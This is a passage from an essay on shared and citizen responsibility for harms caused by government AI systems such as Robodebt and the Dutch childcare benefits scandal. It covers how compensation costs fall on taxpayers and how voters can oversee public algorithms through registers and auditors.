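Buddeberg, following the book, wants workers to form unions across borders and civil society to press for stricter laws, and she would add higher taxes on AI companies. She is not optimistic, because the companies control much of the social media where the debate takes place. Governments have also tended to weaken laws about conditions at firms' suppliers, even when the opponents of those laws were less powerful than AI companies. She still holds that a low chance of success does not cancel the duty, which exists because the imbalance of power is unjust. Acting together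 can at least help keep the injustice from growing and keep people aware of it.

This reply is still partly about results, since keeping an injustice from growing is a kind of success. But a duty to take part in an effort is different from a duty to succeed, and someone can meet the first by writing to her representative about a bill that will probably fail. The odds matter more when she is choosing between causes. If she has one free evening a month and could use it either to campaign against the whole AI industry or to get her own city to ask its suppliers about annotators' pay, the city effort's better odds are a good reason to choose it.

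### Harms that nobody can trace

Browne gives another reason to look beyond liability in *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance*. Regulators of AI mostly pursue harms they can trace to somebody's fault, but some of the injustice AI contributes to can't be traced that way. The two kinds of harm are often mixed together. Amazon, for example, built a tool to rank job applicants and dropped it after finding that it marked women down. The bad tool was Amazon's fault, but it had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and no court could identify everyone who had made the industry male-dominated.

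Browne treats political responsibility as what Kant called an imperfect duty, one that leaves people some freedom over when and how to act on it, like the duty to help people in need. Because people put off such duties, Browne looks to the state as well as to social movements, and wants public bodies in which laypeople think ahead about what a technology could do to society. One model is Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, where laypeople serve with doctors and scientists. Another is the Irish Citizens' Assembly, which began to discuss the constitutional ban on abortion in 2016. Its members recommended a change, and voters repealed the ban in 2018.

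Bodies like the Irish Citizens' Assembly can act before anyone has a claim for damages. But that assembly had only 99 citizens and a chair, so a similar one on AI would give a few people a serious way to meet their responsibility and leave millions of others with little more to do than before.

### Whether the model lets people off

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), admired it but objected to dropping blame. If responsibility concerns only the future, someone who has a responsibility to help change an unjust system but does nothing for a year starts the next year with the same task and no blame for the last one, and this can continue indefinitely.

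Barry and Ferracioli (2013) make a similar objection in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. They think Young's model is unfair to people who have already done their part. A country that cannot afford to improve its factories because it wasted its money on weapons could ask more careful countries to pay a larger share, simply because they now have more capacity. The model also gives people little incentive to act today if they know that nobody will hold the delay against them.

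Young's answer was that people who do too little deserve criticism but not blame. The difference is hard to see, since blaming someone mostly means criticizing her for failing to do what she ought to do. A better answer is that people can be blamed later if they fail to do their part, like the print-shop colleague who refuses to cover for an absence. Persson and Hedlund likewise note that a forward-looking responsibility can easily turn into a backward-looking one when someone fails to meet it. An Australian was not at fault merely for living in a country with harsh benefit rules. But a government politician who read about Robodebt's false debts in 2017 and asked no questions could be at fault for that, and he had far more power to act than most voters did.

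Barry and Ferracioli say that holding people responsible for past inaction would bring Young's view much closer to the liability model. This concession seems acceptable, because she could still say that people have a duty to change a system even if they did nothing wrong by joining it.

Guljar (2026) offers a different defense of Young in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, proposing penalties meant to disrupt an unjust structure rather than give wrongdoers what they deserve. For instance, a government might bar an AI supplier from public contracts until the supplier published its annotators' pay. On Guljar's reasoning, the government could do this even if the supplier had only followed industry custom.

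Barry and Ferracioli also think that Young makes ordinary liability look narrower than it is. If two people each light a fire, and the fires join and burn down a house, both are liable even if either fire alone would have destroyed it. Many people can be liable for the same harm in this way. Barry and Ferracioli add that Young overlooks politicians. One of her examples is Sandy, a single mother who struggles to find an affordable flat when she has to leave her building. Young presents this as a case with no culprit, but political leaders decide how much to invest in social housing. This objection is even stronger for government AI, because nearly every system was approved by somebody. It is weaker when applied to the public attitudes that made approval easy.

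Arendt warned that where all are guilty, nobody is. Her warning does not count against Young's theory itself, which builds on Arendt's distinction between guilt and political responsibility. Young calls nobody guilty merely for taking part, and she wants courts to convict the thugs who beat garment workers. But talk of shared responsibility may still help the guilty in practice. The Dutch parliamentary committee criticized several institutions, and in January 2021 prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax office. There is no evidence that the breadth of the criticism influenced them, but a parent might understandably feel that nobody had been punished for a harm that everybody was responsible for.

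It helps to treat the two kinds of responsibility as covering different things. According to *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War*, one merit of Young's model is that it directs Americans towards abolishing the "war machine", including the country's many foreign bases, that contributes to unjust wars. After Minab, the officers who approved the target would answer for the strike, while other Americans could press Congress to restore the teams that worked to prevent civilian deaths. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown extends Young's argument to a duty to take part in global civil society, which matters especially where the victims have no vote in the country that harmed them.

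Gunnemyr's *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it. A retired Norwegian statistician with no connection to Dutch childcare benefits might have a duty to explain the risk model's flaws if a Dutch member of parliament asked for help. A Kenyan annotator takes part in the AI industry every working day, but may have neither the time nor a safe way to protest. Participation may therefore be only one of several reasons for responsibility. This makes little practical difference to citizens, since nearly everyone who lives in a country takes part in its public systems.

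### Consumers and citizens

Some critics think that talk of individual responsibility mainly helps powerful companies. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that moralizing about people's use of AI draws attention away from the companies that design the products and the governments that could regulate them. They compare fans' criticism of Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video to criticism of the climate activist Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles. They also discuss the calls for users to be less polite to chatbots after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, remarked on the cost of politeness. Another example is the disclaimer telling ChatGPT's users to check important information, which leaves them to catch the errors. They do not excuse misuse, and they accept that lawyers who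 cited false AI-generated information in court deserved their penalties.

Maitra and colleagues say that studies of the climate debate establish that personal and political accounts of responsibility are often mutually exclusive, because public attention is limited. The research is more divided. In 2017 Seth Werfel reported survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. People he asked to report how they had saved energy after the Fukushima nuclear plant shut down were less likely to support a higher carbon tax. In 2019 David Hagmann and colleagues found in six experiments that support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose to enrol households in green electricity by default. But the researchers could remove this effect by telling people how little the default would achieve and by making the tax seem less costly.

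Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber, however, found in 2021 that focusing on personal behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Brownstein, Madva and Kelly, in *Individualism, Structuralism, and Climate Change*, argue that personal and structural reforms can reinforce each other. Appeals to change personal behaviour still sometimes weaken support for political action, and the danger seems greatest when a small step makes people feel that the problem is nearly solved.

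These studies deal with climate and mostly with household habits, so they are indirect evidence about AI and about appeals to consumers. Appeals to citizens are different because they call for actions such as voting, organizing, or demanding a law. Maitra and colleagues want compensation, product recalls and new legislation, which governments are unlikely to provide unless citizens press for them. Their criticism works against telling people to thank a chatbot less often, but not against Young, who thought a lone shopper could achieve almost nothing. Buddeberg addresses people both as users and as members of the political public, and the criticism applies at most to what she asks of users.

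The line between appealing to consumers and recruiting people for a campaign is not perfectly sharp. Activists who handed out leaflets outside clothing shops were doing both. With public AI, appeals to consumers make little sense anyway, because a parent who dislikes how the tax office scores her claim cannot take it to a different tax office.

A minister could still use citizens' responsibility as an excuse by saying that voters had demanded a hard line on fraud, as some had. But he had the power to ask how the software worked and to stop it, and by Young's guides that gives him much more to answer for than the people who voted for him.

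## Who pays compensation, and how the cost reaches citizens

In December 2020, the Dutch state promised to compensate the parents it had wronged. The money comes from the national budget, not from ministers personally, so everyone who pays tax in the Netherlands contributes, including people who voted against every cabinet involved, foreign residents who have no vote, and the parents themselves.

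### The Dutch scheme

Each parent whom the state recognizes as a victim gets at least 30,000 euros, however small the loss. After a full review of their files, about 60 per cent of these parents have received exactly that sum and the rest have received more, with an average of about 40,400 euros. These figures come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's answers to questions from the lower house of parliament.

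By the end of 2025 the state had recognized 43,753 victims and paid them about 1.7 billion euros in this way. The whole operation had cost about 6.9 billion euros. The rest covered other expenses, including clearing the parents' debts, help from their local councils, further damages, staff, and payments of up to 10,000 euros to each of more than 100,000 children.

The government has made 11.6 billion euros available, roughly 640 euros per resident in a country of about 18 million, and hopes to finish by the end of 2027. In October 2026, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that the minister in charge, Sandra Palmen, still expected to stay within the budget. Palmen is the lawyer who recommended compensation in a 2017 memo that her superiors ignored.

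The compensation office has been slow. Judges had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times. Late decisions can also lead to penalty payments, which taxpayers fund. By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had claimed damages beyond the standard sum, and only 3,300 had a result. Most parents take these claims to a foundation that was settling about 300 a month in September, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Palmen said it needed to settle at least 675 a month. Over the 15 months to the end of 2027, the higher rate would settle the claims of more than 10,000 families instead of 4,500.

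The state may also have paid many people it did not owe. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims. That would be nearly half of all recognized victims, and their compensation would total at least 600 million euros. Internal emails and memos show that officials warned about the problem, but the figure of 20,000 rests on anonymous estimates. The ministry is not asking for the money back, and demanding 30,000 euros from each of these parents would resemble the original scandal.

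The cost could still grow. In a ruling published on 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim, and three members of parliament asked the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). The government had treated its payments to children as a gesture of support, and paid damages for the whole family through the parent. If 120,000 children could each prove a further 5,000 euros of harm, that would add 600 million euros.

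### Robodebt's two settlements

Australia has settled with Robodebt's victims twice. The first settlement, in November 2020, ended a class action just before trial. The government agreed to refund what people had paid, cancel the remaining debts, and add 112 million Australian dollars, roughly representing interest. Nearly 400,000 people were entitled to a share of that sum, an average of about 280 dollars each before legal costs.

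The royal commission then uncovered how much officials had known about the scheme's legal problems, and the claimants went back to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, about 125,000 people will share this money, an average of 3,800 dollars each, and the government expects to pay it before the end of 2026. The claimants who represented the others in court will each get between 20,000 and 25,000 dollars. One is Katherine Prygodicz, who began the case after the agency twice pursued her for a debt of more than 14,000 dollars.

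The average payment in the second settlement is more than 13 times that in the first. The software's errors were the same, but the evidence about officials had changed. So the public pays more when officials turn out to have behaved worse, even though ordinary taxpayers are no more at fault.

In September 2026 the government announced a bill to exempt the new Robodebt payments from income tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the exemption, someone paying tax at 30 per cent could lose 1,140 dollars of an average payment, and someone still on benefits could have their allowance cut because the agency counted the compensation as income.

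### From the budget to a person's share

A state that owes compensation can raise taxes, spend less on something else, or borrow. Chinen (2014), in *Complexity Theory and the Horizontal and Vertical Dimensions of State Responsibility*, discusses the first two and points out that international law mostly ignores them. In 2010, for example, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Paraguay responsible for 13 deaths in an indigenous community that lacked medical care. Two years later, arbitrators ordered Paraguay to pay a private investor 39 million dollars plus interest. Money that goes to the investor cannot pay for a clinic, but the international rules on state responsibility do not expressly allow anyone to take this into account. The lawyer Ian Brownlie argued in a case against the Czech Republic that arbitrators should consider it, but Chinen thinks most lawyers would treat that as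 a minority view.

The philosopher Collins, reviewing Pasternak's *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, adds that these routes affect people unequally. Spending cuts hurt those who rely on public services, and government borrowing can raise interest rates for people taking out loans. If a government compensates the victims of a welfare scandal by cutting the welfare budget, other benefit claimants bear most of the cost.

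Any way of dividing the cost can be written as a formula:

person's share = total cost × (person's weight ÷ sum of everyone's weights)

People disagree about which weights to use when dividing the cost among citizens. An example could use the 475 million dollars from the second Robodebt settlement and assume, in round numbers, that 15 million Australians file income tax returns and together pay 300 billion dollars a year in income tax.

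If everyone has a weight of 1, each person's share is 475 million dollars ÷ 15 million people, or 31.67 dollars. If the weight is the tax a person pays, everyone contributes about 0.16 per cent of her tax bill, which is 7.92 dollars for someone who pays 5,000 in tax and 158.33 dollars for someone who pays 100,000.

Weighting each person's share by fault requires guesses. Suppose 50 ministers and senior officials each get a weight of 10,000, three million voters who knew about the false debts and wanted the scheme to continue each get 1, and everyone else gets 0. The weights total 3.5 million, so each of those voters pays $135.71 and each minister or official pays about $1.36 million.

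| | Equal shares | By tax paid | By fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with no tax to pay, opposed the scheme | $31.67 | $0 | $0 |
| Nurse who pays $20,000 in tax, had never heard of it | $31.67 | $31.67 | $0 |
| Manager who pays $100,000 in tax, wanted it to continue | $31.67 | $158.33 | $135.71 |
| Minister who pays $100,000 in tax and approved it | $31.67 | $158.33 | about $1.36 million |

A tax office could calculate the first two columns but not the third, because Australians vote in secret and nobody keeps a list of who approved of Robodebt.

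The 15 million taxpayers include victims. Under equal shares, a victim who receives 3,800 dollars contributes 31.67 of it herself, and the 125,000 victims together supply almost 4 million dollars of their own compensation. Exempting them would cost every other taxpayer only 27 cents more. The sums are larger in the Netherlands, a smaller country with a much more expensive scheme. If the cost fell equally on all residents, a couple with two children would bear about 2,600 euros of it. An average award more than covers that, but a family whose claim the office wrongly rejects pays its share and gets nothing.

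The actual distribution of the cost is closer to weighting by tax paid than to the other two, though value-added tax and company taxes also contribute. It doesn't match any theory that makes *citizens* liable, because foreign residents pay Dutch taxes without having had a say in the national government, while most Dutch citizens who live abroad pay little or nothing.

### Which weights are fair

*Sharing the costs of political injustices* (Pasternak 2011) compares dividing the cost equally among a democracy's citizens with dividing it according to each citizen's personal connection to the injustice. Pasternak grants that the second fits our idea of fairness. In her later book, she accepts that the blameworthy should pay first where that is practical, but she thinks it almost never is. As Collins summarizes her reasons, there are rarely enough blameworthy people to cover the whole cost, and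 assigning blame can damage society and takes resources from the state's other duties.

Where blame will not work, Pasternak offers a checklist:

- If the wrong came from a reasonable attempt to protect people's rights, they should share the cost roughly equally.
- They may also share it equally if they are rich and the wrong was egregious.
- If some people gained from the wrong, they should pay.
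- If the victims are fellow members of the society, everyone should pay an equal share.
- If none of this applies, the cost falls equally on the citizens who take part in the state willingly.

Under this list, Australians could share the cost of Robodebt equally because its victims were mostly other Australians. That reason would not apply to Minab, but the second item might, because Americans are rich and killing more than a hundred children was egregious.

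Collins finds that item puzzling, since if people should pay because they are rich, the richer ones should surely pay more. This seems right, and is a reason to prefer the second column of the table to the first. Collins also questions whether blame is so impractical. Pasternak wants international policymakers to find better ways of taking money from the rulers of repressive states, and if they can do that, they could presumably take money from democratic ministers too.

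Collins's own proposal in *Distributing States' Duties* uses the example of five teenagers who do odd jobs together for pocket money. Tim is chatting as they carry a bookcase downstairs, and he stumbles, so the bookcase breaks a child's foot. Dawn had watched every step. Splitting the medical bill equally would be unfair to Dawn and would give Tim little reason to be careful next time. The group also could not simply vote that its poorest member should always pay.

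Pasternak defended equal shares by appealing to solidarity, using the example of people who push a car out of the mud together and deserve equal thanks. Collins imagines that they push too far and run over the owner's cat. If one of them was standing in front to check that the way was clear, Collins argues, he should come forward and take most of the owner's anger.

Collins therefore wants each person's share to depend on why the group has a duty. The reasons can include having done wrong, being able to help, having benefited, or having a special relationship with the victim. One first divides the cost among the reasons by their importance, then divides each part among the members according to how much that reason applies to them. If the only reasons are wrongdoing and ability to pay, and wrongdoing matters twice as much, the wrongdoers pay two-thirds of the cost and those who can afford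 it pay the rest.

Under this approach, wrongdoers would owe about 317 million of the 475 million dollars. Split among fifty ministers and officials, that would be more than 6 million each, which few of them could pay. Collins calls the unpaid part a shortfall and allows the state to pass it on to other members only if a further reason, such as benefit or ability, would have given the state a duty to the victims anyway and applies to those members too. One such reason is a damaged relationship, in which people have lost confidence that the other side will treat them decently. Robodebt plausibly caused many people on benefits to lose that confidence. Australia as a whole can afford to repair the relationship, so most of the shortfall would fall on taxpayers according to their means. In practice, Collins's method is close to ordinary taxation, after a serious attempt to make the wrongdoers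 pay first.

Huseby reaches a similar order by a different argument. The people morally responsible should pay as far as possible, and after them the citizens who are able to, if the prospect of paying encourages them to control their state. He exempts citizens whom the state has oppressed, and he does not think poor citizens owe anything to better-off victims. When citizens could pay but others could do so more easily, he weighs the fairness of asking those others against the loss of the citizens' incentive. He admits that his view makes people pay for what was, from their point of view, bad luck. But the victims had worse luck, and he thinks it makes sense to spread misfortune according to people's ability to bear it.

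After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a United Nations commission awarded about 52.4 billion dollars in compensation, which Iraq finished paying out of its oil income only in 2022. Many Iraqis who paid were not yet born in 1990, and the others could not have voted Saddam Hussein out. They were poor, and charging them gave nobody an incentive to restrain him.

In *Should Citizens Pay for the Costs of Their State's Unjust Actions?*, Munro (2015) begins from the same case and argues that only people who are morally responsible for an unjust act should have to pay for it. Because victims often cannot find out who those people are, he adds that someone who culpably keeps that evidence from the victims can become liable for the harm herself. This principle would apply to the Australian officials who concealed the legal advice, and possibly to whoever is holding back the Pentagon's report on Minab.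 But none of them could pay hundreds of millions, so the principle works better as a supplement to public compensation than as a replacement.

### Why officials and suppliers rarely pay

Victims usually sue the state because it can always pay. The state could try to recover the money from the officials responsible, but governments rarely do, for a decent reason. An official who could lose her home over an honest mistake would avoid making decisions or refuse every doubtful claim. That reason is much weaker when an official knew that a scheme was probably unlawful.

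In 2024, an Australian Public Service Commission inquiry into Robodebt found that twelve current and former public servants, including two former heads of the department that ran the scheme, had broken the service's code of conduct. Those who had left could not be penalised. Those who remained could be fined at most 2 per cent of a year's salary, so an official on 200,000 dollars would pay no more than 4,000, about the average payment to a victim. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025. Taxpayers also paid for former ministers' lawyers at the royal commission.

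Robodebt had no software supplier to pursue, and it is not clear that the private debt collectors have returned any of their fees. The department had also paid the consultancy PwC for a review that PwC never delivered in final form. PwC reportedly agreed in 2023 to refund about 850,000 dollars, which would go to the government and not to the victims.

The Dutch ministers resigned, but they paid no compensation. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation partly because the state is immune from prosecution. In December 2021 the Data Protection Authority fined the tax office 2.75 million euros for its use of nationality data. The fine moved money within the state's budget rather than to the parents, so it cost taxpayers as a whole nothing.

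There is no sign that Palantir has paid anything to the victims of the Minab strike. American courts often protect contractors who build equipment to the government's specifications, and some have extended this protection to contractors whose work is part of combat operations. Suing the company would therefore be difficult even if better evidence came out.

Shirley Porter is one of the few politicians who did pay. She settled with Westminster council in 2004 for about £12 million, less than a third of what she owed. The money went to the council, not to the tenants it had moved. By then Parliament had abolished the auditors' power to make councillors repay such losses. Suppliers sometimes admit an obligation without paying. Fujitsu, whose faulty accounting software led the British Post Office to prosecute hundreds of innocent branch managers, told members of parliament in January 2024 that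 it had a moral obligation to contribute to their compensation. By mid-2025 the public had paid out more than £1 billion, and Fujitsu had not named a sum.

Huseby's argument about incentives applies better to department heads and software suppliers than to voters, because they can often stop a faulty system the same day. A contract that made the supplier pay, say, the first tenth of any compensation would probably prevent more errors than charging the public the whole sum.

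### Payments to foreign civilians

The parents in Minab have much weaker legal claims than the Dutch or Australian victims. The Foreign Claims Act lets the American military compensate foreigners whom its personnel harm abroad, for example in a traffic accident, but excludes harm from combat. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the government for its employees' negligence, excludes both harm in foreign countries and the military's combat activities in wartime.

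Commanders can instead offer condolence payments, which express sympathy without admitting legal liability. After American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military offered about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded. Congress later authorized up to $3 million a year for such payments worldwide, but the Pentagon made none in 2020.

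Iranian families have received much more in the past. In 1988 an American warship shot down the passenger plane Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars for the 248 Iranian victims, again without admitting liability. Families got 300,000 dollars for each wage-earning victim and 150,000 for each of the others.

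The United States could afford to pay compensation for the 157 dead whom Airwars has identified in Minab. At the Kunduz rate, the payments would total 942,000 dollars, or about half a cent per American tax return. At the 1996 rates, counting every adult as a wage earner, they would total about 28.7 million dollars. Prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so that is close to 60 million dollars today, or 37 cents per return.

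It is unclear whether the United States has offered the families anything, and the country has little reason to while it does not accept responsibility for the strike. It was also under more legal pressure in 1996, because Iran had a case over the airliner that was based partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship. Iran can't use that treaty for a strike in 2026 because the United States announced its withdrawal from it in 2018. Without a court that can hear the case, compensation depends on Congress or on diplomacy between two countries that have just been at war.

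States pay the least compensation for their wrongs to people abroad, who need it more. Neither Huseby's test nor Collins's justifies paying them less. Americans can afford the compensation, and they are as well placed to restrain their military as Australians are to restrain a welfare agency.

### When a private company causes the harm

Taxpayers can also end up paying for harm caused by AI that the state neither built nor used. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, or more than a liability cap requires it to pay, the victims bear the rest unless the government covers it, for example through a guarantee.

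Nuclear power is the usual model for combining company and public payment. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every operator buys insurance for its own plant, and after a serious accident at any plant, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. Together these supply roughly 16 billion dollars. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress undertakes to consider how to compensate the remaining victims. If an accident caused 50 billion dollars of damage and Congress covered the remaining 34 billion, the cost would be about 210 dollars per tax return.

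Several legal scholars have proposed a similar arrangement for catastrophes caused by AI. Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in a 2025 interview that he expected the government to become AI's insurer of last resort in some form. That November, an OpenAI executive suggested that the government might help guarantee the financing of AI chips, but the company quickly said it was not seeking a guarantee. Such a guarantee would have covered loans for equipment, not compensation for people harmed by AI systems.

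Legislators have mostly considered limits on liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work. The original version of SB 813, a California bill from the same year, would have given legal protection to developers certified by approved private bodies. The SAFETY Act of 2002 already limits how much the makers of approved anti-terrorism technology can owe after a terrorist attack, and the approved products include a weapons scanner that the company Evolv markets as using AI.

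None of these caps requires the government to pay anyone, but taxpayers can still bear some of the cost. People with large uninsured losses turn to public hospitals and disability benefits, and a government may find it politically impossible to leave thousands of victims with nothing. In 2025 the European Commission decided to withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove AI liability claims. The withdrawal could also shift costs to taxpayers, on a smaller scale.

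The reasons for making citizens pay for their state's wrongs apply poorly to harms caused by a company's AI. Citizens did not authorize the company, and a public guarantee weakens its incentive to be careful. The public's ability to pay is a reason to help victims, but not to release the company from liability. If a parliament guarantees losses from AI, it can charge companies a fee in advance that reflects the risk. Nuclear insurers can estimate their risk from decades of operating records, but no comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI. The fee would therefore be partly a guess, and taxpayers would cover the difference if it were too low.

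## What citizens should do to oversee public AI, and when to protest

Citizens pay compensation after a system has harmed people, and they may also have a duty to help prevent the harm. Most of them could say they didn't know about the system, which is sometimes a very good excuse. In 2015 an ordinary resident of Utrecht could hardly have learned that the tax office was scoring parents for risk, and nobody can have a duty to object to something they had no means of discovering. An Australian who skipped every newspaper article about Robodebt in 2017 has a much weaker excuse.

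### When ignorance is an excuse

Pasternak counts citizens as authors even of policies they have never heard of, except in cases of deception or what she calls "deep" secrets. Schwenkenbecher explains that a deep secret covers something citizens would no longer regard as part of a project they could agree to. The names of a country's spies are a shallow secret, since people who want an intelligence service accept that it won't publish them.

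Rafanelli thinks secrecy can also limit authorship when people know about it. She imagines Thanh, an American who knows his government has secret procedures for dealing with threats to national security. He accepts them on the condition that they respect basic human rights, for instance by targeting people only when there is enough evidence against them. Then he learns that the government has been watching the general population. Rafanelli thinks he was no more an author of this surveillance than Claudia was of the ban on Muslim immigrants.

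Pasternak might well excuse Thanh too, since mass surveillance looks like a deep secret. The two views differ in milder cases, because Pasternak considers what citizens in general could accept, while Rafanelli considers what the particular citizen did accept. If a welfare office secretly bought data on claimants' shopping, most people might tolerate it while Thanh would not, and only Rafanelli would then excuse him. She still expects him, once he finds out, to help get the policy repealed and keep it from coming back.

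Oversight depends more on whether people know that a secret exists than on whether they know its details. In 2010, the legal scholar David Pozen called a secret deep when outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about. Americans know that their military keeps target lists, so a senator can ask who checks them, but members of the Dutch parliament could not ask about a risk model until they had heard of it.

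Schwenkenbecher doubts that even manipulative states often keep their citizens completely uninformed. Soviet citizens did not talk openly about the Gulag, but they knew it existed, and the terror would not have worked otherwise. This is right about terror, but a scoring system works just as well if nobody has heard of it. Officials often think secrecy makes it work better, because people who know what raises a score can avoid it.

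Some ignorance is people's own fault. In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who injures a baby with a treatment that a recent journal article had warned against. He didn't know of the danger because he hadn't read the journal, and any blame he deserves comes from that failure. Citizens have no professional duty to read journals, so the standard for them has to be lower. It might be reasonable to excuse a citizen if an ordinary person who followed the news would not have known either. By this standard, ignorance of Robodebt's false debts stopped being an excuse early in 2017, but ignorance of the lawyers' advice remained one for as long as the departments hid it.

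Officials can also be as ignorant as citizens about a public AI system, because they may never have examined it. In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority said that the tax office had so far examined only 3 of 100 algorithms, according to Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht* (2026). The office cannot publish the error rate of a system it has never tested. Citizens can't find that rate by reading more, but they can demand that somebody do the testing.

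### What the public registers contain

Governments can make systems easier to find by publishing a list of them. Britain's list uses a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, on which public bodies explain how and why they use each tool. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires records mainly for tools that deal directly with the public or strongly influence decisions about people. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported that there were 59 records in May 2025, about a year after the government made the form compulsory for central departments. The total later reached 125.

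According to the *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account on the OECD's AI policy website, departments kept a promise to publish every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. But the promise didn't cover the public bodies attached to those departments, and outsiders can't check whether officials identified every relevant tool.

The Dutch register is much larger. It had 675 entries at the start of 2025, and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 on 5 June 2026, from 513 organizations. More than a third of the country's 342 municipalities had published nothing, including Maastricht, Dordrecht and Gouda, while Amsterdam had published 69 entries. A town with no entries may use no such software, but a city the size of Maastricht more likely uses some and has not registered it.

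No law requires Dutch public bodies to fill in the algorithm register. When parliament asked whether one should, the junior minister responsible, Eddie van Marum, replied that it was not yet the right time and that he preferred to develop standards that independent auditors could check (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Departments promised, however, to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and a letter to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's publications website, reported that the justice and asylum ministries were on course.

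The entries are often thin. Government auditors examined 37 from ten national organizations, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarizes their findings. Officials nearly always completed the administrative fields, but they listed almost only pros under the heading for pros and cons, and they left the field for impact assessments empty in two thirds of the entries. An outsider could not follow a third of the entries. Five of the ten organizations had no procedure for registering software bought from a supplier. The auditors also examined how eight organizations managed their algorithms, and only three could largely show that an algorithm complied with European privacy law.

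Since 2022 the agency behind the childcare scandal has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare allowance, so that it can offer them a personal adviser before the debt builds up. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. In May 2025 the national Court of Audit warned that staff who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December that the agency was still using the algorithm and had not put it in the register. The agency means to help parents with this system, which is very different from the old risk model. But a mother who tells her adviser about a problem with her paperwork cannot look up in the register who else may see what she said.

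Since February 2025, Australia has required most national agencies to publish short statements explaining how they use AI, rather than setting up a register. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes a study, led by University of Sydney researchers, which found that many agencies' statements were hard to locate or contained little meaningful information.

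Citizens learn least about police, military and national security uses of AI, which can do the most damage. Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows officials to withhold information that could endanger safety, hamper law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or help people to game a system. The requirement to publish covers only central government, so local police forces can choose whether to do so. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, police and border agencies will register theirs in a non-public part of the EU database. The US Defense Department is exempt from publishing the yearly inventories of AI uses that other American agencies produce, so people mostly learn about Maven from the press.

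The American government also tests the most advanced commercial models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give officials early access to them. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, citizens cannot know what the government tests these models for or what it would do if one failed.

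### What a voter can reasonably do

Reading every entry in the Dutch register, at 20 minutes each, would take about 483 hours, or twelve working weeks, and the reader would still not know whether any of the systems worked. Citizens also have little personal reason to try, because one vote almost never decides an election. The economist Anthony Downs made this point in 1957 about political information in general.

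The sociologist Michael Schudson suggested a more realistic standard in *The Good Citizen* (1998). He compared citizens to parents watching small children at a swimming pool, who aren't gathering information but will jump in if something looks wrong. Parents can do this because they know what a child in trouble looks like. But few people can see from an entry in an AI register that something is wrong with a model, so voters depend on others to tell them.

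In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made a related distinction between two ways the American Congress can supervise agencies. Its members can patrol like police, looking for problems themselves, or rely on fire alarms, meaning complaints from citizens and interest groups. Voters cannot check thousands of algorithms themselves, but they can complain when a letter from the benefits office makes no sense, and insist that somebody with enough power to act on the complaint responds.

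A voter therefore meets most of her duty of oversight by supporting and heeding the people who can inspect public AI, such as auditors, judges, ombudsmen and reporters. This might take an hour a month. She could read what the national auditor found about the tax office, ask her representative what the government will do about it, and consider the answer when she votes. People with more power or free time can do more, as Young's guides imply.

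Voters can judge an auditor much more easily than a model, so relying on an auditor doesn't just move their blind trust from the tax office to the auditor. They can find out whether the government can sack the auditor, whether the auditor can demand files, and whether the reports are published in full. They also don't have to believe everything an auditor writes, as long as they want a proper answer from a minister who disagrees with it.

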